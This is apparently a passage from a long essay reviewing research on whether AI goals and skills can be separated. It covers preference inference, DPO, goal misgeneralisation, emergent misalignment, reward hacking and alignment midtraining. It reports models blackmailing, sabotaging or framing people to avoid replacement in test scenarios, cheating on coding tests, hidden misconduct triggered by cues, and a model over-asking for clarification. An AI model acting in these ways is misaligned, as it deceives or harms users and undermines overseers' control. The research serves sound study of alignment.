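Leo thinks rain is twice as likely as Ruth does, but he cares half as much about what happens if it rains. Both carry an umbrella, and they prefer carrying one to leaving it at home equally strongly.

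Two people can differ in both beliefs and goals and still bet the same way, so a bet may not expose the difference. Suppose Ruth thinks the chance of rain is 25%, and a pound is worth the same to her in any weather. She will pay up to £2.50 for a ticket that pays £10 if it rains. Leo thinks rain is twice as likely, so he would pay up to £5 if he valued money as Ruth does. But if a pound is worth only a third as much to him in rain as in dry weather, he too will pay no more than £2.50.

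The exchange works only if the value of an outcome may depend on the state in which it happens. An observer who assumes that a pound is worth the same whether or not it rains can infer beliefs about rain from betting prices. That assumption is usually fair for rain, but not for every event. A patient who refuses a bet that pays out only if he dies in surgery may expect to survive, or he may have no use for money once he is dead.

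Ruth and Leo would also behave differently if they could switch on a machine that guarantees rain. Ruth would switch it on and take her umbrella, which is worth 8 to her instead of 5. Leo would leave it off, because rain with an umbrella is worth only 4 to him. But this test works only if they care whether it rains and not why. The formula also allows peculiar tastes that depend on what caused the rain. A man with Leo's beliefs would switch the machine on if carrying an umbrella in rain were worth 4 to him when it would have rained anyway and 12 when the machine had caused the rain, because the average is 8, as it is for Ruth.

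One argument for the obliqueness thesis is that beliefs plainly depend on intelligence, so if belief and value are interchangeable in this way, values probably depend on it too. I don't think this follows, because the exchange concerns what an observer can attribute to an agent. Ruth and Leo still differ, since Ruth will be more surprised than Leo if it rains. *Realism and representations in decision theory* makes the point more generally about several variants of expected utility theory, whose representations determine the same preferences but are not all psychologically equivalent.

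### What economists assume

*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares how economists and computer scientists infer what people want from what they do. Both fields model an agent whose policy depends on its reward function, its beliefs about what each action will lead to, and how much it discounts the future. Many combinations of these produce the same policy, so researchers have to fix some of them in advance.

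Researchers may treat the reward as known and infer beliefs. If a tennis player who is serving gets 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it, her choice of serves is evidence of what she believes each serve will achieve. Or they may assume that her beliefs match the true probabilities and infer the reward. They can also watch her in two environments where the same actions have sufficiently different results, which is enough to identify her rewards up to a constant. Each method can go wrong if its assumption is false. For example, a researcher who assumed that a player bribed to lose was trying to win would wrongly infer that she expected her bad serves to work.

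### A good planner, a perverse one and a habit

These methods also assume that the agent plans competently. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They model a person as a reward function and a planner. The planner includes all the person's biases and turns the reward function into a policy, which specifies what the person would do in every possible situation. They then suppose that an observer knows the entire policy and ask which pairs of planner and reward function would produce it.

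Any reward function will do, because there is always some planner that converts it into the observed policy. Three very simple pairs fit every policy. Take a woman called Vera, who always drinks tea in the morning and coffee in the afternoon:

| Explanation | Reward for her usual drink | Reward for the other drink | How the planner chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good planner | 1 | 0 | Takes the highest reward |
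| Perverse planner | −1 | 0 | Takes the lowest reward |
| Fixed habit | 0 | 0 | Ignores rewards and follows the timetable |

All three predict the same drink at every hour. Similarly, a chess player who keeps giving away her queen may be skilfully trying to lose, or she may want to win but consistently choose the moves least likely to achieve it.

Watching for longer does not help. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) proves a general form of this for two possible worlds that would leave exactly the same records but call for different actions. Any method that relies only on the records will fail at least half the time in one of the worlds, however many records it has. Interventions or reliable statements of preference can show which world is the real one. In Armstrong and Mindermann's set-up, though, the policy already covers every situation an experimenter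 could arrange and every answer Vera could give. If she says "I like tea", that is more behaviour, and a perverse planner who hates tea would say it too. Her statement is evidence of what she wants only if the observer assumes she is sincere.

This ambiguity matters when building a machine to serve people's wishes. If the machine cannot rule out any reward function, then whatever it does will be, under some reward function, at least half as bad as the worst possible conduct.

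A machine that infers goals from behaviour could also misread the effects of manipulation. Suppose an advert manipulates a woman into buying a product. The advert may have overridden her wishes, or she may be perfectly rational and have always wanted to own the product in situations where she has seen the advert. Both accounts fit her behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann show that a machine that assigns even a small probability to the second kind of account may calculate that its best option is to manipulate people into wanting things that are easy to supply.

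### Why the simplest explanation may be wrong

When two theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces a pair, much as Legg and Hutter measured the complexity of an environment. They argue that the three silly pairs are about as simple as any pair could be.

Suppose the shortest program for Vera's whole policy takes 1,000 bits. Running the planner on the reward, for any pair that fits, generates the policy. If the instruction to do so takes 20 bits, every such pair must take at least 980 bits, because a shorter one would give a program for the policy of under 1,000 bits. The silly pairs consist of the policy plus a similarly short instruction, such as "do this and ignore all rewards", so they take about 1,020 bits. A sensible account of Vera, which separates what she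 wants from the mistakes she makes, could therefore be at most about 40 bits shorter.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but do not prove, that a sensible account would be much more complex. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible account has to divide each price into a part that reflects desire and a part that reflects bias. People disagree about how to do this, and the same person may give different answers depending on the order of the questions. The policy doesn't settle these disagreements, so the account needs extra information to make the division.

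Even if they are wrong about this, simplicity can't rule out the reverse of the sensible account. Reversing both the planner and the reward leaves the policy unchanged and adds only a few bits to the description. A simplicity rule could therefore find a detailed and plausible theory of what Vera wants, but rank it barely above the theory that she wants the exact opposite.

The measure could be changed in several ways, but none clearly helps. A program's length depends on the programming language, so someone could invent a language in which the sensible account is a single character, but that would just build the answer into the language. Counting running time as well as length doesn't rule out the fixed habit, because it runs as fast as the policy itself. Requiring the planner and the reward to be equally complex excludes all three silly pairs, but it allows mixtures, such as Vera acting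 out of habit in some situations and planning well in others.

People still routinely judge one another's wishes and mistakes, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share what they call normative assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. A common assumption in computer science is noisy rationality, which holds that people choose at random but are more likely to choose options they value more. This rules out the perverse planner, but it handles consistent mistakes badly. If someone forgets her umbrella every day, it implies that she likes getting wet. A more promising method starts from noisy rationality and adjusts the planner to fit the agent's systematic errors.

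Harding and Sharadin rely on an assumption of this kind when they test whether a model is trying by appealing to the *best* explanation of its output. Assumptions that work when people interpret each other may be less reliable for language models. We know from our own experience roughly how a tired or greedy person goes wrong, but we know much less about which mistakes are natural for a language model.

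### Recovering a reward from a trained model

In reinforcement learning, a developer knows the reward because she chose it. With the usual method, outsiders can work out the reward from the finished model only if they also know what the model was like before training.

Developers who train a language model on rewards commonly subtract a penalty for departing from the original model. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, explain why. Without the penalty, the ideal result would be a model that gives only the highest-scoring answer and never anything else. With it, the ideal probability of an answer *y* to a prompt *x* is

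π(*y* | *x*) = π₀(*y* | *x*) × exp(r(*x*, *y*)/β) / Z(*x*)

Here π₀ is the original model, r is the reward, and β is the strength of the penalty. Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) applies the same formula to training on human feedback and to training on rewards that a program can verify.

Suppose a model gives a cautious answer with probability 0.9 and a blunt one with probability 0.1. Its developer sets β at 0.5 and trains it with a reward of 0 for the cautious answer and 1 for the blunt one. This multiplies the blunt answer's probability by exp(1/0.5), or about 7.4, giving 0.74 against 0.9 for the cautious answer. Dividing each by their total gives probabilities of about 0.45 for the blunt answer and 0.55 for the cautious one. Another company, using the same β, could reach the same probabilities by starting with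 a model that gives each answer half the time and setting the reward for the blunt answer about 0.1 lower than for the cautious one. The models' answers to this prompt therefore can't show which company encouraged bluntness and which discouraged it.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, solve the formula for the reward:

r(*x*, *y*) = β log(π(*y* | *x*)/π₀(*y* | *x*)) + β log Z(*x*)

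Someone who has the original model and knows β can therefore recover how much more reward one answer earned than another. In the example, the first term is about −0.25 for the cautious answer and 0.75 for the blunt one, which gives the difference of 1 that the developer chose. The rewards themselves remain unknown, because adding 5 to the reward for every answer to a prompt would produce the same model. This problem is milder than Vera's because the missing information exists and the developer probably has it stored, although real training only approximates the ideal result.

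Rafailov and colleagues turned the formula into a training method called direct preference optimization. People compare two answers to the same prompt. In a standard statistical model, the probability that they prefer one answer depends on the difference in reward, so an answer whose reward is higher by 1 is preferred 73 per cent of the time. Direct preference optimization uses these comparisons to train the language model directly, without the usual separate reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, relative to the original model. In tests with models of up to 6 billion parameters, it worked at least as well as the usual procedure.

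A distinction between knowing and choosing motivated this work. Rafailov and colleagues want a coding assistant that can recognise common programming mistakes without making them, and a language model that has learned of a popular misconception but doesn't assert it. But their method stores knowledge and preferences in one network, which they describe as representing "both the language model and the (implicit) reward".

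For any two models that give every answer some probability, the formula supplies an implicit reward for which one is the ideal result of training the other. A model fine-tuned on recipes therefore has an implicit reward for recipes, whether or not anything in it represents or seeks a reward. Korbak and colleagues read the same mathematics as belief rather than desire. They treat the original model as a prior opinion and the reward as evidence that updates it. They also argue that reward maximisation doesn't explain the method's success, since maximising reward without the penalty ruins a model, while some methods that aim at a target distribution without reinforcement learning do well. They admit that their view does not yet explain some regularities in how reward grows during training. Either reading may be useful to an engineer, but we can't determine from the formula which one describes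 what the network is doing.

### Why desires cannot simply be beliefs about what is good

David Lewis tried to prove that we cannot do without value by treating a desire as a belief that something is good. That idea may seem plausible if numbers can be shifted so freely between belief and value. *Desire as belief* (Lewis 1999, a reprint of the 1988 paper) starts with a case that seems to favour his opponents. A philosophy department must appoint either Neiss, your friendly and fair-minded old friend, or Meane, who is quite the opposite but slightly better at philosophy. You vote for Meane, against all your desires, because you believe that appointing Meane would be good. Lewis replies that you also have a "cold" desire to hire the best candidate, and that nobody ever said only warm desires can move us.

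*Desire-as-belief revisited* (Bradley and List, 2009) gives a short version of Lewis's proof against the thesis that how strongly you desire something equals how strongly you believe it is good. Lewis also assumes Invariance, which says that learning that something is true doesn't change how much you desire it. Together, the thesis and Invariance imply that learning that Neiss got the job must never change how strongly you believe that appointing Neiss is good. But ordinary learning can easily make your beliefs about these two things depend on each other.

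Suppose you think it is as likely as not that Neiss will get the job, and as likely as not that this would be good, and you see no connection between the two. Then a well-informed colleague tells you that if the department doesn't appoint Neiss, it will have missed a good appointment. That excludes one of the four possibilities:

| Possibility | Before the remark | After the remark |
|---|---|---|
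| Neiss gets the job, and this is good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Neiss gets the job, and this is not good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Neiss doesn't get it, but it would have been good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Neiss doesn't get it, and it would not have been good | 1/4 | 0 |

You now believe to degree 2/3 that appointing Neiss would be good, so according to the thesis you desire it to degree 2/3. You then hear that Neiss has the job. Only the top two rows remain possible, and they are equally likely, so your desire falls to 1/2 merely because you learned that it had come true, which contradicts Invariance.

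Bradley and List answer that in such cases there is no reason to insist on Invariance. The colleague's remark was about what would follow if Neiss *didn't* get the job, so once you hear that Neiss did, it is no longer evidence about the merits of the appointment, and it makes sense to reconsider them. The remark causes trouble because it mixes facts and values, and Bradley and List show that separating the two avoids the problem. If the probability of each possible world is the probability of its facts times the probability of its values, then learning a pure fact never changes your opinion of what is good, and the thesis and Invariance are compatible.

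Bradley and Stefánsson (2016), in *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance*, go further and argue that Invariance contradicts the decision theory Lewis was using. In that theory, developed by Richard Jeffrey, the desirability of something measures how welcome the news of it would be. Suppose surviving the day is 20 points better than not surviving it, and no news at all scores 0. If your chance of survival is 50 per cent, the news that you will survive scores 10 and the news that you won't scores −10. If the chance is 90 per cent, they score 2 and −18. Once you are certain of surviving, the news that you will survive scores 0. A desire measured this way must fade as its object becomes certain, even though you care no less about being alive.

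But Bradley and Stefánsson reject the simple thesis for a different reason. Suppose your friends Ann and Bob are about to drown. You are nearly certain that saving Ann would be good, and you want to save both about twice as much as you want to save her alone. If desire equals degree of belief, your degree of belief that saving both would be good would have to be nearly 2, but no probability can exceed 1. With six friends in the water, your confidence that saving any one of them would be good could be at most 1/6. Byrne and Hájek, in *David Hume, David Lewis, and decision theory*, had examined how Lewis's case fares under rival versions of decision theory. According to Bradley and Stefánsson, the drowning example also defeats simple versions of the thesis that rely on causal decision theory, which rates an action by what it would bring about.

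The example is convincing, and it favours Broome's alternative of matching desire to *expected* goodness. It is less clear whether this alternative escapes every proof of Lewis's kind. Nissan-Rozen (2015), in *A triviality result for the "desire by necessity" thesis*, shows that Broome's thesis and three other reasonable conditions can hold together only in trivial cases. Bradley and Stefánsson find Broome's thesis consistent with decision theory so long as the content of a claim like "this is good to degree 5" isn't fixed.

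Hájek and Pettit (2004), in *Desire Beyond Belief*, had defended a similar way around Lewis's proof, which keeps the meaning of "good" fixed while a person's beliefs change. If "good" depends partly on the speaker's state of mind, its meaning can shift as she learns, and the proof fails. Lewis thought this too easy, because for almost any desire one can find some proposition that the person believes to the right degree. Hájek and Pettit reply that several established theories of ethics do make "good" or "right" depend on the speaker. This dependence saves the link between belief and desire, but a follower of Aquinas, who thinks the intellect discovers what is good, may not want to save it in this way.

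Lewis's proof therefore refutes a narrower thesis than he hoped, and only under assumptions that his critics have good reason to reject. Even if a thesis of this kind succeeded, it would not merge the intellect with the will, since rationality can require two things to match without making them the same thing. Bradley and Stefánsson point out that such a thesis is a claim about what rationality requires, and that a Humean can accept it.

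### The same behaviour from different programs

A system may have a goal even if an observer can't identify it. Suppose one route planner searches its map for a route to a stored destination, and another gives the same directions from a list of saved routes. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that an observer can describe either of them as a good planner, a perverse planner or a fixed habit. But only the searching program has a separate goal, and it keeps that goal however an observer describes it. The theorem is also no evidence that an actual system has a separate goal, since it applies equally to the program that uses a list.

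In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, kings and tens, and can lose only if Bob holds both remaining tens. That is unlikely, but Bob has been betting very confidently. Alice calls instead of folding. She may have either of two goals that are exact opposites in this hand: she may want his money, or she may be attracted to him and want to flatter him by letting him win.

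They then write two short programs for Alice. In one, she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. In the other, she estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is *below* one half. Both programs call, but anyone who reads the code can see that Alice is pursuing money in the first and pursuing Bob in the second.

Reading the code helps only if its labels are accurate, since a quantity named "chance of winning" might track something else. In a neural network the numbers have no labels, and researchers must experiment to find out what they represent.

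## Whether training can change goals or skills alone

Developers can change a model's training and compare the results, which gives them evidence they couldn't get by observing a finished model. If skills and goals are separable in training, a developer should be able to change one without changing the model's scores on tests of the other.

### The agent that ran past the coin

Some of the clearest evidence for separation comes from video games. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to play CoinRun, in which a character runs past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin. The game generates new levels automatically, so the agent couldn't succeed by memorising a few. The agent's only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin. In every training level, the coin was at the right-hand end.

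The experimenters then put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Running to the end and getting the coin had always earned the same reward, so nothing in training had favoured the intended goal.

Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation. An agent can also miss the coin because it is lost, so their definition has two conditions. The agent must earn little of the intended reward, and its path must be more probable if it was pursuing some reward than if it was following a rule with no aim. Like other ways of inferring goals from behaviour, this test requires prior assumptions about which goals are likely.

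The same effect appeared in mazes. An agent trained with cheese always in the top right corner kept going there when the cheese was elsewhere. Another had learned to reach a yellow line, and when it had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, it usually chose the gem. In a third game, the agent earned rewards only for opening chests, and keys were scarce during training. When keys became plentiful, it often collected all of them before opening the remaining chests, treating keys as a final goal rather than a means, although the spare ones were worthless.

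Putting the coin in a random place in just 2 per cent of the training levels was enough to change the agent's goal, making it much more likely to pursue the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find them anywhere. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent learned to go for the coin by training further in the new levels without any reward information. Scores can easily mislead, however. In the same study, a baseline agent got the coin 55.5 per cent of the time, and the ordinary trained agent did only slightly better, perhaps because it was better at avoiding monsters.

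These experiments are good evidence that one set of skills can serve more than one goal. But running to the end and running to the coin require almost the same moves, so the results don't show whether the agent would keep its skills if it switched to a very different goal. The agent also may not have had a single goal, since Langosco and colleagues found that the part that chose moves and the part that estimated future reward had learned different substitutes for the coin.

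### Insecure code and the teacher's request

Training a language model on one kind of bad behaviour can produce many others. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, on coding tasks whose answers contained security flaws that the user hadn't asked for and wasn't warned about. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the resulting models praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Broad bad behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow task is called emergent misalignment.

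The size of the effect depends on which questions are asked. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the original study found a misalignment rate of 20 per cent on eight questions that the experimenters had picked for their interesting results, but only 6 per cent on 48 questions chosen in advance.

Betley and colleagues also trained two sets of control models:

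| Training set | What the user asks for | What the model learns to write | Misconduct on unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure | Ordinary code | Code with hidden flaws | Broad |
| Secure | Ordinary code | Sound code | Near zero |
| Educational | Flawed code for a legitimate purpose, such as a class | The same flawed code | Near zero |

The models in the educational control were trained to write exactly the same code as the misaligned ones. If skill at writing insecure code caused the misconduct, both groups should have misbehaved. The groups differed in the apparent intention behind the code. Someone who hides flaws in a stranger's program is probably malicious, whereas someone who writes flawed examples for a teacher is being helpful.

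GPT-4o could presumably write flawed code on request before this training, so the fine-tuning mostly changed when it wrote such code. The experiment is therefore better evidence that one bad tendency is linked to others than that skills are linked to goals.

Dubiński and colleagues have since found that training on the educational set can also produce misaligned answers. GPT-4.1 trained on this set gave almost none when asked the usual questions, but when the same questions came with a note about preparing materials for a class, an average of 7.1 per cent of its answers were misaligned. Asked about gender roles, for example, the model gave a balanced answer without the note and said that women belong in the kitchen with it. Models trained on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers in either case. The stated purpose seems to have confined the misconduct to one setting without entirely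 preventing it. The effect was much weaker in GPT-4o, at 0.3 per cent.

### Cheating with permission

The insecure code was an artificial training set, but developers can also produce misconduct by accident. A model trained by reinforcement learning may learn reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the job, for example by passing a program's tests without solving the problem. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that a model that learned to reward hack on coding tasks from the company's own training also misbehaved in other situations.

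They also found that telling the model during training that cheating was permitted substantially reduced the spread. Dubiński and colleagues, who recount this result, call the method inoculation prompting. The training still includes the cheating, but the instruction gives it a harmless explanation, much as the teacher's request did for insecure code.

Dubiński and colleagues tested how complete this protection is. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code with a system prompt (a standing instruction that precedes the conversation) describing it as a malicious assistant. This inoculation suppressed the misconduct when the prompt was absent. But the model still gave many misaligned answers under harmless prompts, including one instructing it to be a direct, honest assistant. The same prompts had no such effect on models trained on secure code.

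Unlike Anthropic, they trained the model on answers it hadn't produced itself, so they ran a closer comparison using deliberately wrong answers to trivia questions. After GPT-4.1 trained on another model's wrong answers, 21.6 per cent of its replies to unrelated questions were misaligned when the inoculation prompt was present. After it trained on its own, the figure was 11.6 per cent, and similar prompts and prompts with the opposite meaning no longer triggered any misconduct. Anthropic's setting may therefore be safer, though the comparison still used fine-tuning on examples, not reinforcement learning.

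Diluting the bad examples can also hide misconduct. In one experiment, GPT-4o was trained on recipes, 20 per cent of which were for fish and contained a poisonous ingredient. The rest were ordinary recipes without fish. The model never gave a misaligned answer when told that the user was bored on a road trip, but it gave one 8.7 per cent of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip. Its accuracy on a test of truthfulness hadn't fallen, so a developer who checked only that score and its ordinary answers would have found nothing wrong.

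### How often the effect appears

Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced emergent misalignment in GPT-4o, then fine-tuned each of 12 open models twice on insecure code. They compared every model with a version trained on secure code, because any fine-tuning can weaken a model's alignment a little. Only 2 of the 12 became significantly more misaligned both times.

Schreiber and Goldstein also saved the models at intervals during training, which let them see what changed first. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93 per cent of the task by step 8 of 40, before any significant misconduct appeared. Across the seven runs with emergent misalignment, the last safe version had learned an average of 93 per cent of the task, though in one run it had learned only 75 per cent. A developer who stops training early can therefore often get nearly all of the narrow habit without the broad misconduct. But a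 version that passes as safe can still have misconduct too slight to be statistically significant. They also found the habit and the misconduct harder to separate when the models trained on medical data.

A rise in bad answers could mean that fine-tuning has made a model less competent. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, checked for this in eight open models. They fine-tuned each on 13 sets of bad examples and tested it for eight kinds of misconduct, excluding questions on the subject it was trained on. For 12 of the sets, they also trained a control model on the same questions with good answers, and the controls hardly changed.

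They score misconduct by how much of the available room for getting worse a model has used up:

Shift = (new rate − old rate) / (1 − old rate)

A model whose rate of deception rises from 10 to 55 per cent has a shift of 0.45/0.9, or 0.5. The table compares each model's average shift with its change in score on tests of science, arithmetic and following instructions.

| Model | Shift towards misconduct | Change in ability (percentage points) |
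|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | −6.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | −1.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | +1.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | +1.3 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | −5.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | +0.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | +0.2 |

Lost ability may explain part of Ministral's result, but Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B behaved much worse while scoring slightly better on ability tests. This is some of the best evidence that training can change conduct without reducing tested skills. The evidence is imperfect because the share of Qwen3-8B's answers that were coherent fell by 26.5 percentage points, so the fine-tuning damaged something the tests missed. Qwen3.8-27B may have resisted the fine-tuning only because the method reached a smaller part of its network.

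Training on insecure code had weaker effects than the original study might suggest. Averaged over the eight models, it produced no misaligned answers to the eight usual questions, although discrimination rose by 0.18 on the fuller test. Models with the same score on the usual questions often showed different kinds of misconduct, so "misaligned" may not describe a single trait.

*SoK* (2025), a study of security problems in AI-written code, reports that fine-tuning Llama and Qwen models on text other than code made their programs less secure, though the programs worked as well as before or better. Hazardous text raised the number of vulnerabilities by 34 per cent, more than twice the effect of harmless text. The training may have changed only the models' conduct, or it may also have reduced their skill, since writing secure code is itself a skill that testing whether programs run doesn't measure.

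An apparent cure for emergent misalignment turned out to depend on a difference in length between the safe and risky training answers. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model on risky financial advice and then on safe advice. About 40 safe examples seemed to realign it, and further training on risky advice did not make it misaligned again. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they made the lengths similar, further training on risky advice could make the realigned model misaligned again.

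### What safety training costs

Training a model to behave better can make it worse at other things. Researchers call this the alignment tax or, for reasoning models, the safety tax. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) defines it as any drop in a model's reasoning score after safety training. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), earlier studies found that training on human feedback made models worse at translation, reading comprehension and answering questions.

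*Safety Tax* (2025) reports that training two models on a dataset of direct refusals to restore their safety reduced their reasoning accuracy by about 15 percentage points each. A second dataset reduced accuracy less but also restored less safety. If this trade-off were unavoidable, it would be strong evidence of entanglement, a link between skills and goals such that changing one changes the other.

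But the loss in reasoning ability depends on how developers write the safety examples. Usually another model or a person writes them, so they differ from what the model being trained would produce. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes rewriting the examples to resemble the model's own output. Compared with ordinary training on the refusals dataset, this improved average reasoning accuracy by 30.2 per cent while the models stayed as safe. Reasoning suffered more when the examples were further from the model's own way of writing. Much of the loss may therefore come from imitating unfamiliar text rather than from refusing harmful requests.

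Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, looked for methods that avoid the tax. They had AI agents invent ways to reduce ten failures, including deception, sycophancy and reward hacking, in open models with a few billion parameters. Each attempt got about half an hour of training on one graphics processor. The agents could see their scores on several safety tests but not on a final one the researchers withheld. The researchers also tested general knowledge, mathematics and instruction-following, and rejected any method that significantly lowered any of these scores.

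For all ten failures, the leading method improved behaviour on the hidden test. Methods chosen for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. These results directly support separation, because changing conduct alone takes only one method that works, even if many others cause damage.

However, Chen and colleagues' filter can miss small losses. If a model scored 70 per cent before training and 68 per cent afterwards, with an error range of 65 to 71, it would pass. They also warn that their methods may harm skills they didn't measure, and they didn't test whether the improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

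A team at Google DeepMind had more trouble when it tried to train good traits into Gemini 3 Flash. It used midtraining, a stage after pretraining but before fine-tuning on conversations, to train the model on documents that described Gemini as having those traits. Early attempts often severely reduced the model's abilities. The team eventually improved its conduct with little change in its scores, partly by mixing in ordinary training examples.

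The team's mistakes show how hard it can be to tell a change in goals from a change in skill. Some of its tests rewarded a model for refusing to use a tool harmfully, but a model that had forgotten how to use tools would also pass. The team also wanted to teach the model to ask for clarification when a request was vague. Each example was sensible, but there were so many that the model asked for clarification even when given "What is 1+1?"

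### Teaching the reasons for good conduct

If a model draws conclusions from the apparent motives behind its training examples, developers may be able to improve its conduct by explaining those motives. Anthropic has adopted this approach. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al., 2026), which the company uses in training, describes the values and behaviour it intends for its Claude models.

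In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested whether training on examples of good behaviour works better when the examples include reasons. They put Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional situations where it could protect its goals by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. It misbehaved 22 per cent of the time on average. Fine-tuning on about 10,000 examples in which an AI behaved well in similar situations reduced the rate to only 15 per cent. When the AI in the examples also explained its conduct in ethical terms, the rate fell to about 3 per cent.

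A smaller dataset did at least as well. In its examples, users faced ethical dilemmas and the AI gave them careful advice, but the AI never faced a dilemma itself. Claude had rewritten each answer to fit the constitution, and this step mattered most. Without it, the rate of misconduct was 19 per cent, compared with about 1 per cent for the full method. In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution and on stories about well-behaved AIs reduced blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent.

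The improvement from the documents survived later reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness, but Kutasov and colleagues don't claim it would survive training that rewards cheating. The same instructions and rewriting could also have made the better answers clearer or more thoughtful in general, so they may have differed from the plain ones in more than their reasons.

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) separated reasons from examples more cleanly in *Model Spec Midtraining*. They trained two copies of a small Llama model on different documents. One set attributed certain cheese preferences to valuing affordability, and the other attributed the same preferences to attachment to America. They then trained both copies on identical conversations that expressed these preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. Afterwards, the first copy preferred cheaper things in art, transport and fashion,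 while the second took more pro-American positions on politics and culture.

They then tried the method on agents that faced replacement and could prevent it by doing harm. One group of models was trained only on good conversations that included written reasoning. Another was trained first on documents explaining the intended values and then on good conversations.

| Model | Misconduct before | After conversations with reasoning | After documents, then conversations |
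|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 48% | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 14% | 7% |

The advantage may shrink with more data. Given enough conversations with reasoning, Qwen3-32B approached zero misconduct without the documents. Both explanations and detailed subrules helped. Models that learned five bare rules sometimes twisted them to justify harm. Qwen2.5-32B did this 20 per cent of the time. Adding detailed subrules reduced this to 12 per cent, and adding explanations reduced it to 2 per cent.

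OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports a less encouraging result. One model was trained on 230,000 documents about AIs behaving well, another on the same number about AIs behaving badly, and a third on neither. All three then received the same training in mathematics, coding and reasoning, with no safety training, and ended up about equally capable. Their behavior differed as expected on multiple-choice questions close to the documents, but the differences mostly disappeared in conversations and in work as agents. On one test, the model trained on documents about bad behavior behaved better than the one trained on documents about good behavior.

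The documents in OpenAI's experiment included the AI's reasons for its choice, so putting reasons in the training text isn't always enough. Kutasov and colleagues combined their documents with fine-tuning or reinforcement learning that required good conduct, and Li, Wichers and colleagues got their best results from using documents and example conversations together. A model may need practice acting on a value as well as an explanation of it.

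### Bound together, or evidence about character

One reading of these experiments is that skills and goals are linked, so that changing one tends to change the other. Another is that training examples are evidence of the character of whoever would write them, and that the model learns from this evidence. Pretraining makes the second reading plausible, because a network that predicts text by millions of people can predict it more accurately if it infers what sort of person is writing.

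The cheese experiment strongly favours the second reading. Both copies learned the same preferences from the same conversations, but generalised them differently because they had been given different explanations. Binding between skills and goals can't account for that difference. The educational control also supports this reading, since the same flawed code had much less effect on a model's other conduct when it came with an innocent purpose. The safety tax is the best evidence for binding, but it shrank when developers rewrote the examples in the model's own style, which wouldn't happen if the link were fixed.

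Bad training doesn't affect a model's answers to all questions equally. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) measured how far a model's internal representation of each of 822 questions was from the average training example before any bad training. After training, the model tended to give worse answers to the closer questions, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and bad conduct. When they instead told models without this training to be evil, they found no consistent pattern. Bad training therefore doesn't just switch on an evil character in an ordinary model.

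Li, Dai and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as code and insecure code as advice, keeping the content the same. Changing the format reduced misconduct by about half on average. If the model had simply inferred that the author was malicious, the format should have mattered much less.

These findings can still fit the character reading if the model learns how someone behaves in particular circumstances. Similarly, if a colleague cheats at cards, we may suspect him of cheating at other games before we suspect him of neglecting his children. The models that misbehaved only on fishing trips or in lessons also seem to have learned behaviour tied to particular circumstances, though sometimes from cues that no person would think relevant.

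Another explanation concerns what the network learns most easily. It could fit the insecure code with either a narrow rule about coding tasks or a general tendency to do harm. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes research suggesting that different bad datasets push models towards a shared internal representation of misconduct, and that this general solution fits the data better and is more stable than a narrow one. That could explain why Schreiber and Goldstein's models learned the coding task first and misbehaved more widely only later.

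Most of these experiments start with a model that already has its skills, so they provide little evidence about whether the model could have learned those skills with different goals. They therefore don't test Railton's hypothesis that moral sensitivity and general ability develop together. A fair test would have to intervene much earlier in training, perhaps by pretraining one model on text with the moral content removed and another on ordinary text, then comparing their general ability.

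## Whether networks store goals and skills separately

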